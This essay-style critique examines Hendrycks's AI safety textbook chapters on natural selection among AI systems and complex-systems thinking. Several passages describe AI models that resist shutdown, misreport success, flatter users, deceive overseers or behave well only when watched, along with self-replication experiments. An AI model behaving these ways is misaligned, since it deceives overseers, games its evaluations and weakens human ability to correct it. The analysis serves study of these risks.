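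None of the conditions involves genes, so they can also apply to things that people copy and change. Hendrycks's examples include an eighteenth-century French tune that survives as "Twinkle Twinkle" while most songs of its time have disappeared, and video-conferencing software, whose makers copied each other's best features. The 2023 paper used web browsers to make this point, and Nazism to show that an idea can spread while destroying the people who hold it. The textbook replaces Nazism with sensational headlines, which spread because they attract clicks.

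AI systems meet all three conditions, but this shows little about how strongly selection affects them, because Hendrycks requires only "non-zero similarity" between one generation and the next. Suppose selection would lower a trait's average level from 0.5 to 0.25 if new systems were exact copies of their predecessors. If new systems keep only 10% of their predecessors' differences from the average, because developers redesign the rest, the average falls only to 0.475.

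Variation also matters to selection only when it affects how fast systems spread. Hendrycks cites Fisher's theorem, by which a population adapts faster when it varies more, but the theorem concerns variation in fitness. A hundred different designs that all spread equally fast would not evolve through selection.

The textbook describes Lewontin's conditions as sufficient for evolution by natural selection. Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) points out that standard summaries of this kind face counterexamples. The philosopher Samir Okasha, whom the textbook cites on another point, has also questioned whether the three conditions are sufficient.

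One difficulty is that a variant can spread for reasons unrelated to the trait in question. In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks recalls that Microsoft helped its browser, Internet Explorer, by making some websites require it and preventing users from removing it. Internet Explorer was slow, so someone who looked only at usage figures might have concluded that slowness helped a browser spread.

The paper's appendix gives stricter conditions, taken from Godfrey-Smith. The trait must help cause the difference in spread, and nothing may systematically alter it as it passes to the next generation. The textbook omits these conditions, although AI developers alter their systems' traits between generations all the time.

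### What the Price equation adds

The textbook does print a formula that the 2023 paper only described, the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price derived in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = Cov(*ω*, *z*) + E<sub>w</sub>(Δ*z*)

The left side is the change in the average of a trait *z* from one generation to the next. The first term on the right is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness *ω*, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is the average change in the trait between a parent and its copies, weighted by each parent's number of copies.

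Suppose that half the chatbots on the market flatter their users and half are candid, and that flattering ones leave three times as many copies:

| | Flattering | Candid |
|---|---|---|
| Candour (*z*) | 0 | 1 |
| Copies left by each | 3 | 1 |
| Relative fitness (*ω*) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of this generation | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the next | 75% | 25% |

Average candour falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the first term is −0.25. If nothing else changed, fewer than 1% of chatbots would be candid after five generations.

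Now suppose developers retrain a third of the flattering copies to be candid. This makes the second term 0.25, and average candour stays at 0.5. The chatbots still vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, so they meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, but the population doesn't change. If developers retrained only 10% of the flattering copies in each generation, the share of candid chatbots would settle at 15%. If they retrained more than two thirds, candid chatbots would eventually replace the flattering ones.

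Developers can also affect the first term, because they help decide which systems get copied. If they copied candid chatbots three times as often as flattering ones, average candour would rise to 0.75.

The equation is correct in all of these cases because it is an identity that divides any change into two parts. Hendrycks writes that it lets us predict what happens when Lewontin's conditions hold. But a prediction also requires knowing how many copies each variant will leave and how developers will change them, and both may differ in the next generation. Matthijs van Veelen, who criticizes how biologists use the equation, and Steven Frank, who defends it, both treat it as an identity that needs further assumptions to predict anything. The textbook doesn't supply those assumptions for AI.

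### Foxes, bacteria and the meaning of "selfish"

To explain why selection favours selfishness, Hendrycks imagines foxes that share all their food. One hungry winter, a fox steals from the common store for herself and her young. They survive while others starve, and over time her selfish descendants take over.

Suppose that half of the sharing foxes survive each winter, that every thief survives, and that young foxes behave like their parents. The ratio of thieves to sharers then doubles every generation, so the descendants of a single thief in a group of 100 become the majority after seven generations. But if the sharers drive out enough thieves that only a quarter of them survive, the ratio halves every generation.

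Hendrycks notes that groups may punish selfishness when food is plentiful, but he concludes that more natural selection means more selfish behaviour. This is true only if selfishness gives an advantage, because more intense selection speeds up the spread of whatever trait has the advantage. Kin selection and the other mechanisms in his discussion of cooperation can give cooperators that advantage.

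His argument also depends on what he calls the *information's-eye view*. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as vehicles that carry genes from one generation to the next. Hendrycks extends this idea to information of any kind, and measures its success by how much space and time it occupies. A musical score buried centuries ago has lasted a long time but occupied little space, while a forgotten hit song spread widely but only briefly. AI systems can pass on information through copied code, imitation, and training data that older models produce for newer ones.

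From this point of view, self-sacrifice can be selfish. In some chains of bacteria, about one cell in ten kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen. Because the others are its clones, this spreads its information. Likewise, an AI system that serves people devotedly is selfish if they respond by making more copies of it and fewer of its rivals. Step 5 is then almost true by definition, but it implies nothing about whether selfish AI systems would harm people.

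Hendrycks defines selfishness as furthering the propagation of one's own information at the expense of others, but in discussing AI he uses the word for systems that expand AIs' influence at the expense of human values. His examples include systems that cause mass layoffs, develop successors that people find harder to interpret, or imitate users' loved ones. These may all be harmful, but each needs its own argument that the harmful trait makes the system spread. An AI accountant, for example, spreads because it is cheap, and would spread just as well if the people it replaced found better jobs.

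In the 2023 appendix, Hendrycks explains that, for simplicity, he calls AI systems selfish if they are not altruistic towards people, even if they are altruistic towards other AIs. He also warns that selfishness need not involve seeking power or preserving oneself, since a parent may spread its information better by giving up resources to its offspring. The textbook leaves out both clarifications and describes the default outcome of natural selection as a landscape of "powerful and selfish" AI agents.

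The second warning applies well to AI. Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators, which make copies of themselves, from interactors, which interact with the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* discusses this distinction. AI developers mostly reuse code, data and training methods, while running agents deal with customers. An agent that resists shutdown may keep itself running longer, but the trait spreads only if developers keep using the methods that produced it. An agent that makes way for a better successor could lead to wider use of the methods that produced it.

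### Conflict inside a system

The information's-eye view also explains how parts of an organism can come into conflict. Only mothers pass on mitochondrial DNA, so that DNA can spread by causing more female offspring, even if this harms the organism's other genes. Hendrycks calls this *intrasystem goal conflict* and compares it to gut bacteria that multiply harmfully after a course of antibiotics, and to power struggles at OpenAI, including the board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. If an AI system divides its task among sub-agents, they might likewise pursue goals of their own.

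In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks called the problem *goal subordination*. One of his examples was the American government, which simultaneously ran one campaign for eating more cheese and another for eating less saturated fat.

These conflicts have different causes. Mitochondrial DNA can spread at the expense of other genes because it reaches the next generation by a different route. The people at OpenAI disagreed about who should run the company, which can happen without selection. A sub-agent could subvert a goal because someone trained it badly. The biology shows that a system can have internal conflict, but most of the examples don't depend on the biology.

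Selection could cause such a conflict if a system reused the sub-agents that seemed to perform best. Suppose one kind of sub-agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks and reports its results honestly, while another succeeds at 60% and always reports success. A coordinating system starts with equal numbers of each, and in every round it copies each kind in proportion to its reported successes. After ten rounds, 90% of the sub-agents are dishonest, and the true success rate has fallen from 70% to 62%.

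If the coordinator checked every report, only 5% would be dishonest after ten rounds. Checking a random half of the reports and discounting the false ones would be just enough to stop dishonesty from spreading. Ordinary auditing would therefore work in this case, where dishonesty can spread without any sub-agent wanting to survive.

### Companies that look ahead

Hendrycks's 2023 paper traced an erosion of safety in AI technology, from the chess program Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to language models whose abilities surprise their makers. The textbook also applies evolutionary theory to the companies that develop AI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and added a capped-profit structure in 2019 because it needed funding. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which then turned to commercial products too.

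He concludes that evolutionary pressures are driving careful researchers to behave like their less careful competitors. But he adds that this involves no "actual selection events" (p. 434), because the researchers are responding to what they expect to happen if they fall behind. The same foresight drives the race models, and he describes it in evolutionary terms.

Selection among companies would be slower, because careless companies could become more common only as careful ones failed or grew more slowly. It would also act on people who did not understand it. Companies that look ahead can change their behavior as soon as they expect a law to take effect, so if Hendrycks's account of them is right, they should be easier to influence than an evolving population.

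His remedies contain a similar confusion. He writes that AI systems' fitness could be influenced "more by natural selection or by the environment," and hopes the environment will matter more. But natural selection happens because some variants do better than others in their environment. Whether a bird's beak is an advantage, for example, depends on the food available.

The advice makes sense if it means changing what the environment rewards. Regulators could make careless systems less profitable, and customers could refuse to buy them. Hendrycks's second remedy, selecting against the most harmful systems and for those that faithfully help people, is much the same. In 2023 he discussed more specific measures, including tools for detecting deception inside a model and an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions.

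### Breeders and wild animals

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that it doesn't follow that they will be selfish. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. The broad sense includes dog breeding, because dogs vary, resemble their parents and have different numbers of puppies. In the narrow sense, selection is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which animals reproduce. Blind selection usually favours selfishness, but breeders have produced meek and obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding.

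On this view, the deciding factor is who controls reproduction. Companies decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated. They don't think this alone makes the systems safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced and competed without human control would be a grave danger.

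Hendrycks answered part of this objection in advance in the 2023 appendix, which the textbook again leaves out. He argued that people who choose AI systems must choose ones that keep them competitive, so "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection." He saw little use in distinguishing this from artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction greatly affects which traits will spread, even though it doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold.

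Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition must reward dangerous products. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures that came to light after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer as it developed. They credit consumers' preferences, regulation and liability laws.

The airline example suggests that competition can protect customers, because passengers are themselves at risk in a crash. Much of the harm from a catastrophic AI system would fall on people who never bought it. Competition gives companies less reason to protect these people than customers, so their protection depends more on regulation and liability.

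In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on AI systems that can evolve. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry responded in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that this distinction is close to his own, but that ecosystem scenarios are further away than the three believe.

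*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a model fails catastrophically in one task out of 100,000, testers who try it on 10,000 tasks have less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure. Customers who give it ten million tasks should expect about a hundred failures.

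Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged animals by their outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but dogs could not work out what the breeder was testing. Suppose 90% of candidate models are harmless, 9% misbehave openly and 1% misbehave only when they think nobody is watching. If testing removes nine tenths of the models that misbehave openly and none that misbehave secretly, the secret group still makes up only about 1% of the remaining models, but its share of all misbehaving models rises from 10% to 53%.

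Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a model might hide selfish aims in this way, but point out that it must already have those aims, so the argument doesn't explain where selfishness comes from. This is a good objection to step 5, but it is less reassuring about safety, because selection can preserve a hidden fault that training produced by accident. Hendrycks argued similarly in 2023 that thousands of generations of punishment have not removed human aggression because aggressive people often behave well when they might be caught.

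The two sides also disagree about how close AI systems are to reproducing on their own. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which models copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in computers. They write that this copying is not yet a result of evolution but makes the ecosystem scenario possible. For evolution to begin, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and survive long enough to compete.

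Most computer viruses reproduce without varying, according to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, so they are a poor guide to AI systems that could rewrite their own code. A commenter on one of Boudry's posts had treated viruses as a reassuring precedent because they have spread since the 1980s without taking over the internet. The two sides are closer on policy, because Boudry supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. He adds that people will need domesticated AI systems to hunt down wild ones, an idea that resembles Hendrycks's AI Leviathan.

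A regulator would still have to know when selection among AI systems was no longer directed by people, as in breeding, and had become undirected, as in an ecosystem. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that developers use measurable thresholds to assess how capable an AI deployment is of evolving. The assessment would have to cover the whole system around a model, because a model that cannot copy itself could still evolve if other software copied and altered it automatically.

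### Selection in experiments

Researchers have begun to study evolution among language models directly. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had agents play a game in which each could give some of its resources to another. After each generation, the half with the most resources survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The agents therefore met all three of Lewontin's conditions.

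Over ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and earned more. Those based on GPT-4o became less cooperative, and those based on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable improvement. All three groups played the same game under the same survival rule, so competition alone didn't determine whether selfishness spread. In the simulation by Tewolde and colleagues in which users switched to the best-scoring models, selection led to almost full cooperation.

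The results may not be due to selection at all. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that a model may tend to make strategies more or less generous whenever it rewrites them, whichever agents survive. This bias belongs to the second term of the Price equation. The paper therefore adds a neutral condition, in which strategies change without selection, to show how much selection contributes. It also hides the market's rules from the agents so that they cannot plan for them.

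Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a new generation could correspond to a company giving underperforming agents a new model or new instructions. They also note that intelligent agents often direct cultural evolution. Their experiment resembles selective breeding more than natural selection, since the researchers decided how many agents would survive and by what criteria.

### Flattery and attachment

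OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, is a commercial example of selection on a trait. The updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. It had released the update because users in trials seemed to like it, although some testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off.

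Hendrycks warned in the 2023 paper that people's approval could train AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers had already measured this tendency, known as *sycophancy*, in 2022. The textbook's discussion of evolution mentions systems that merely appear safe but omits the more specific warning about sycophancy.

The episode also bears on Boudry's argument that a deployed language model's future does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. That may be true of a single conversation, but ratings from many conversations can affect how the company trains the next version, so flattering answers can become more common without any model wanting to survive. The ratings selected among answers rather than whole models. OpenAI then chose between whole models when it released the update and again when it withdrew it.

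Both sides can therefore cite this case as evidence. Users' approval favoured a trait that was bad for them, as Hendrycks would expect, and the developer removed it once people complained, as a breeder would. The developer could act quickly because the flattery was obvious. Milder flattery might please users just as much and attract fewer complaints.

Hendrycks also predicts that people will resist the deactivation of AI systems they grow attached to, especially systems that imitate loved ones or plead not to be switched off. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Some users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

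Users' attachment therefore delayed the model's retirement by about six months, which supports the prediction that users will resist. The delay doesn't support Hendrycks's further suggestion that such systems could become impossible to remove. However, a model with more devoted users, or one that ran important services, would be harder to retire.

OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it seemed cold. From the information's-eye view, this may matter more than the delay, because a trait that people liked in the old model was passing to its successor. The change was deliberate, so it fits Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding. It also fits Hendrycks's point that competition limits what breeders can choose, since a company that ignored such complaints could lose customers to a friendlier chatbot.

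## Complex-systems thinking and what it advises

Chapter 5 is about systems in which many parts keep affecting one another. For example, ChatGPT's users influence how OpenAI trains its models, and the models influence the users. Hendrycks uses the chapter to give general advice on making AI safer without creating new problems.

### Bicycles, gases and ant colonies

You can understand a bicycle by studying each part and then combining what you learned, which Hendrycks calls the mechanistic approach. The pedals pull the chain and the chain turns the wheels, so you can work out the bicycle's speed from the speed of the pedals. Nobody could follow each of the roughly 10²³ particles in a box of gas, but a statistical approach works because the particles move independently enough for physicists to derive pressure and temperature from averages.

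Neither approach works for an ant colony, because the ants' influences on each other are too irregular to trace and too strong to average. An ant remembers things for a few days at most, yet colonies have returned to the same trails after years. Hendrycks calls such features *emergent*, meaning that the whole has them but none of its parts do. He defines a complex system as one with many interconnected components and emergent features that nobody can, in practice, derive by analysing the components in isolation.

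The words "in isolation" matter, because a complex system can have a simple explanation if that explanation includes the interactions between its parts. Suppose two paths lead from an ant nest to food, one half as long as the other. Ants that happen to take the short path return sooner, so scent builds up faster on that path and attracts more ants. The colony finds the shorter path although no ant compares the two. Watching a single ant would not reveal this, but it follows from a simple rule for how ants respond to each other's scent.

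### Seven hallmarks

Scientists have no agreed definition of complexity, so Hendrycks also lists seven hallmarks. He looks for each in neural networks and in society.

| Hallmark | AI example | Social example | Support in the textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Large language models learn three-digit arithmetic | A company's safety culture | Illustrations |
| Feedback and nonlinearity | A system that plays against itself must keep improving | Early funding brings results, which bring more funding | A worked-out model, but of animal populations |
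| Self-organisation | Parts of a network take on roles that nobody planned | Academics choose their own questions | Illustrations |
| Self-organised criticality | An ability appears suddenly in training | Policy changes quickly after years of campaigning | Measurements of sudden change only |
| Distributed functionality | One neuron responds to many features | A campaign survives when members leave | Illustrations |
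| Scalable structure | Errors fall predictably as models grow | Crime grows faster than a city's population | Measured power laws |
| Adaptive behaviour | A model learns a task from examples in its prompt | Campaigners change tactics | Illustrations |

Hendrycks defines scalable structure most precisely. Under a power law, one quantity varies with another raised to a fixed power. A city's infrastructure grows with its population to the power 0.85 and its crime with the power 1.15, so a city twice as large has about 1.8 times as much infrastructure and 2.2 times as much crime. For language models, he gives a formula from the AI company DeepMind:

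*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *N* is its size, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E* is the error no model could avoid. DeepMind estimated α at about 0.34, so doubling a model's size removes about 21% of the second term. The formula makes large models more predictable, at least in their average error, which is in some tension with the chapter's warnings that growth brings surprises. Hendrycks's political example of scalable structure is a hierarchy of local councils and national governments, which isn't a power law.

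For feedback, he uses the logistic map, a formula for how an animal population changes from one generation to the next:

*x*<sub>n+1</sub> = *rx*<sub>n</sub>(1 − *x*<sub>n</sub>)

The population *x* is a fraction of the largest population the environment could support, and *r* is its growth rate. If *r* is 3.2, populations that start at 40% and 40.1% settle into the same alternation between 51% and 80%. If *r* is 3.8, the same two populations are at 33% and 82% after twelve generations. Mathematicians call this behaviour chaos. It can arise from one equation with one variable, so a system can be very hard to predict without being complex.

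Hendrycks describes a feedback loop in which people may need more AI systems to keep up with the ones already running some operations. Whether this runs out of control depends on how much more automation each round requires, which he doesn't estimate. If every 100 automated tasks create a need to automate 50 more, an initial 100 tasks will grow to a total of 200. The total grows without limit only if every 100 tasks create a need to automate at least 100 more.

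A critical point is a boundary between two states, where a small event can have effects of any size. A sandpile is self-organised because it reaches its critical slope by itself as grains keep falling, whereas a nuclear reactor stays critical because operators keep it there. Hendrycks's AI example is *grokking*, in which a network suddenly learns to handle new cases long after it has mastered its training examples. In the study he cites, accuracy on new cases stayed near zero for 100,000 training steps and approached 100% by a million. He presents this as an effect of scaling up networks, but these networks were trained for longer, not given more neurons. The result also doesn't show that a network keeps itself near a critical point.

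His best-known example of distributed functionality is a contest at a 1906 fair, where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. But averaging separate guesses is the statistical approach he uses for gases. It works best when the guessers don't influence each other, so the contest is a poor example of complexity.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

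Emergence is the most disputed hallmark. The claim about arithmetic goes back to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, who called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats figures for three-digit addition, shown in the middle column below.

| Model size | Whole answer correct | Each digit correct (reconstructed) |
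|---|---|---|
| 6 billion parameters | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion parameters | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion parameters | 80% | 93% |

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that such jumps may come from the scoring, since one wrong digit makes the whole answer count as wrong. The last column illustrates their point, on the assumption that answers have three digits and that the model gets each one right or wrong independently. Each time the model doubles in size, the score for whole answers rises by about 6 points at first and then by 19. The score for single digits rises by about 19 points and then by 13, so the sudden jump disappears.

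The dispute continues. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a reply in which Du and colleagues compared models by their error in predicting text rather than by their size. Some abilities appeared only once this error fell below a threshold, even with smooth scoring. Others attribute the new abilities to larger models' skill at learning from examples in a prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still treats the suddenness as contested.

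Hendrycks's safety warning doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack 82% of the time. The attack becomes practical quite suddenly, although the underlying skill improves smoothly. Testers could anticipate this by measuring the steps separately, but if the skill itself jumped at a threshold, they might have no warning.

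Krakauer and colleagues object that a jump in test scores isn't emergence in the scientific sense. To them, emergence means that a system has become organised so that a shorter description can predict its behaviour. Engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and mass without tracking molecules, and this doesn't require any sudden change. Evidence of emergence in an AI system must therefore come from inside the network.

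One candidate is OthelloGPT, a model that learned only from sequences of moves in the board game Othello and seemed to form an internal picture of the board. Krakauer and colleagues note that another study found something more like a large collection of rules of thumb.

Their definition leads almost to the opposite of Hendrycks's warning. He associates emergence with features that analysts cannot derive, while they associate it with features that make a system easier to predict and control. For example, if a deceptive model had a compact internal representation of deception, engineers could look for that instead of tracking billions of numbers.

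### Biases that appear only in groups

Experiments with groups of language models provide stronger evidence for Hendrycks's claim that the whole can differ from its parts. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli published a study in *Science Advances* in which models repeatedly met in pairs and each chose a name from a list. They gained points if their choices matched and lost points otherwise. Each remembered only its own recent meetings, but whole populations settled on a single name. Some populations favoured particular names even though the models had no such preference when tested alone. Small groups that kept choosing a different name could also get the rest to switch to it.

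A simple calculation shows how a group can acquire a bias. Suppose half of a large population starts with name A and half with name B, and everyone meets one partner per round. After a mismatch, agents that chose A switch 45% of the time, and those that chose B switch 55% of the time. After about 22 rounds, more than 90% of the population will choose A. A tester would find no bias in the agents' first choices alone, but could predict the result by also looking at how agents react to disagreement.

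Companies that test models one at a time could therefore miss problems that appear when many copies interact. But the choice of a name is harmless, and the study doesn't show how often groups of models develop dangerous habits.

### Complexity or ignorance?

Hendrycks concedes that complexity can be "a feature of our understanding of the system" rather than of the system itself. Superconductivity, in which cold materials conduct electricity without resistance, seemed complex until physicists discovered that the electrons form pairs. Treating the pairs as the basic units allowed a fairly simple explanation. Neural networks could likewise come to seem simpler if researchers found the right units to study. Hendrycks notes that researchers have had few successes so far, and those took great effort.

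This concession weakens any argument that AI is hard to predict because it is complex. If "complex" partly means that nobody can yet predict the system, the argument is circular. It is informative only if the difficulty tends to accompany other features that observers can check separately.

The hallmarks are meant to supply such features, but philosophers have questioned such lists. In *What is a complex system?*, Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011) argue that some of the usual features are neither necessary nor sufficient for complexity and that others are too vague to be useful. They offer their own list of necessary conditions, which they admit may not be sufficient.

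Of the existing numerical measures, they prefer *statistical complexity*, which is roughly the amount of information about a system's past that helps to predict its future. A series of fair coin tosses scores zero, because past tosses don't help to predict later ones. A series that alternates between heads and tails scores one bit, because you only need to know which came last. Hendrycks similarly ranks systems by how much information it takes to predict them accurately, but by his standard coin tosses would count as very complex, because reproducing the series requires a record of every toss.

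*Measuring complexity* (2019) uses a later scheme by Ladyman and Wiesner, which separates the conditions for complexity from its products. A complex system must meet all the conditions, including disorder, feedback and many interacting elements. It must also show at least one product, such as nonlinearity or self-organisation. Hendrycks combines feedback and nonlinearity in a single hallmark, although in this scheme feedback helps to cause nonlinearity.

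Under this scheme, the label "complex system" fits AI systems in use better than it fits many networks on their own. In a simple image classifier, signals travel from input to output without looping back, so the trained network has no feedback of its own. A chatbot has some feedback, because each word it writes becomes part of its next input. It has much more once users react to it and a company retrains it.

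### Five lessons

Hendrycks draws five general lessons for AI safety:

1. Theory cannot reveal every way an AI system might fail, so developers need experiments.
2. AI systems may pursue subgoals at the expense of the goals people gave them.
3. A safe system may stop being safe when developers scale it up.
4. The best way to build a large safe system is to start with a small one and scale it up cautiously.
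5. Human supervision is not enough, because people make mistakes and AI systems may act too fast for them.

He supports the first lesson with drug trials, which doctors need because nobody can work out all of a new drug's effects in advance. The comparison is good, and it doesn't depend on the hallmarks. His example for the second lesson is a politician who wants to improve people's lives, concentrates on creating jobs, and approves a factory that leaks toxic waste. A single person can make that mistake, so the lesson has little to do with complexity.

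The fourth lesson resembles a maxim from John Gall, whose humorous book on why systems fail is on the chapter's reading list. Gall claimed that every complex system that works evolved from a simple one that worked. Hendrycks cites large companies, which usually start small. But most small companies never become large, so looking only at the successful ones doesn't show how reliable gradual growth is.

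He accepts that the third lesson limits the fourth, and calls cautious scaling the best option but not a guarantee. He doesn't say how large the steps should be. Small risks add up, as they do in a series of AI races. A 5% chance of missing a new danger at each doubling in size would become a 40% chance of missing at least one over ten doublings. Smaller steps would reduce this figure only if they gave testers a better chance of noticing each danger.

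### Wicked problems and second chances

Hendrycks distinguishes three kinds of task. A *puzzle*, such as a sudoku, has one right answer and supplies all the information you need. A *problem*, such as a broken car, takes some investigation, but you can tell when you have fixed it. A *wicked problem*, such as climate change or inequality, has no single cause or final solution, and any attempt to solve it may make something else worse. He considers AI safety a wicked problem.

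That is reasonable for the whole field, but much of the work is on ordinary problems. For example, engineers can test whether a model can reach the internet from inside a sealed computer system, and they will know when they have closed a gap.

The planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber set out the idea of wicked problems in 1973. One of their criteria is that such problems offer no opportunity to learn by trial and error, because every attempt has lasting consequences. For example, a city that builds a motorway in the wrong place cannot simply undo it. Hendrycks leaves this criterion out and recommends trial and error.

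The omission matters most for the worst risks. A reader of the third post in *Pragmatic AI Safety* asked what use an iterative approach would be if humanity got no second try with a dangerous AI system. One answer is to experiment on small, contained systems first, as doctors test a new drug on a few volunteers. But results from a weak model are useful only if they also hold for a stronger one, and according to the third lesson, they may not.

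### When interventions backfire

Chapter 5 lists many well-meant measures that failed. Australia imported cane toads to eat the beetles that were destroying its sugar cane, but the toads poisoned native animals. China killed sparrows to protect its grain, but the locusts that the sparrows would have eaten did more damage. These cases fit the theory well, because the harm came from interactions between species that the planners had not understood.

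Other examples don't need the theory, because anyone who had thought through the incentives could have foreseen the results. Northern Ireland paid businesses slightly more for burning wood pellets than the pellets cost, so some businesses heated empty buildings. In a 1994 football tournament, any goal in extra time counted double. Barbados, which needed to win by two goals, was leading Grenada 2–1 near the end and tried to score an own goal to force extra time.

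Hendrycks uses driving in cities to illustrate both the diagnosis and the recommendation. In 1989, Mexico City barred each car from the roads on certain days, depending on its number plate. Pollution fell at first and then rose above its original level, because people bought second cars, which were often old and dirty. He suggests that the amount people wanted to drive was a *stable state*, like a ball resting in a valley, and that buying second cars was a *restoring force* that pulled the system back. On this view, governments should change the stable state itself instead of pushing the system away from it. His example is the Netherlands, which built good cycle paths and where people now make about 27% of their trips by bicycle.

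Hendrycks admits that such explanations are "largely speculative", and the metaphor of a restoring force doesn't fit the facts very well. A restoring force returns a system to where it was, but pollution in Mexico City rose above its earlier level. He also compares complex systems with chemical equilibria, which only partly oppose a change, according to Le Chatelier's principle. If that comparison held, the driving ban would have achieved some of its aim.

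A calculation based on household incentives explains more. Suppose each household drives one car five days a week and causes one unit of pollution each day it drives. Banning the car on one of those days reduces the household's weekly total from 5 to 4. If the household buys an old car that pollutes three times as much and drives it on the banned day, the total rises to 7. The ban increases pollution if more than a third of households do this. An official could have estimated that share with a survey before introducing the ban.

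Common sense about incentives therefore explains most of this example. The theory adds the useful habit of asking what people will do instead. The same question applies to limits on AI. Kaplan's warning that a limit on text prediction would push companies toward reinforcement learning resembles the prediction that drivers will buy second cars.

Hendrycks also recommends Donella Meadows's introduction to systems thinking. Meadows ranked the *leverage points* at which people can change a system, putting numbers such as taxes and subsidies near the bottom and rules and goals much higher. But a small change in a number can be decisive if it crosses a threshold. In Northern Ireland, a subsidy slightly below the cost of the pellets would have removed the reason to waste them.

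### Root causes and systemic factors

The chapter's last piece of advice is to look beyond the immediate cause of a disaster. In 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that killed thousands of people. One explanation blames workers who let water into the pipes. Hendrycks prefers to point to management, which had neglected safety systems and staff training, so some accident was likely. If an AI system causes a disaster, he expects people to ask which product failed and to overlook the competition that made its developer hurry.

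He makes a similar argument about the First World War. If Franz Ferdinand had survived, some other event might have set off the war. Suppose such an event had a 10% chance of happening each year. Preventing one would still bring ten more years of peace on average, while easing tensions enough to halve the annual chance would bring twenty. Immediate causes are therefore still worth preventing, as are faults in individual AI products.

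In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika argued more fully against looking for root causes, writing that a simple chain of events leaves out feedback and indirect causes. They listed factors that affect safety indirectly, such as whether operators have become used to false alarms and how much safety features cost. They quoted the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who considered safety culture, meaning an organisation's attitudes to safety, the most important of these factors.

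The third *Pragmatic AI Safety* post uses complexity to argue that a research project can be worthwhile without a short, direct path to preventing catastrophe. Avoiding smoking, for example, is a good way to avoid cancer, although nobody can prove that smoking caused a particular case. But researchers established the danger of smoking with statistics from large numbers of people, and the post acknowledges that nobody can collect such data on existential catastrophes. It relies instead on factors that have helped in other industries.

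Another reader objected to the post's claim that reductionism is not enough. The reader pointed out that epidemic models start from simple assumptions about people and apply them repeatedly. If each infected person infects two others when nobody is immune, an epidemic shrinks once more than half of the population is immune. Such a model handles feedback and has a tipping point. But it does not analyse people in isolation, so it is a weaker counterexample to the textbook's later definition than to the post's claim.

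### Steinhardt's version and its critics

Jacob Steinhardt, in whose lab Hendrycks was a PhD student, presented a more compact version of the argument in 2023. He reduced the hallmarks to two, emergence and feedback loops, and derived the others from them. He argued that traditional engineering is not enough to control deep learning systems, and that these systems may develop goals of their own, such as preserving themselves or growing.

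His advice is more specific than the textbook's. He warns against training a model first with overseers who make many mistakes and then gradually improving them, because the model could learn to deceive them and get better at it as they improve. Suppose the model gains one point when a deception works and loses one when an overseer notices. If overseers notice 40% of attempts, deception earns 0.2 points on average, so training encourages it, whereas if they notice 90%, it loses 0.8 points on average. He also recommends training models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point, and he advises against building some systems at all.

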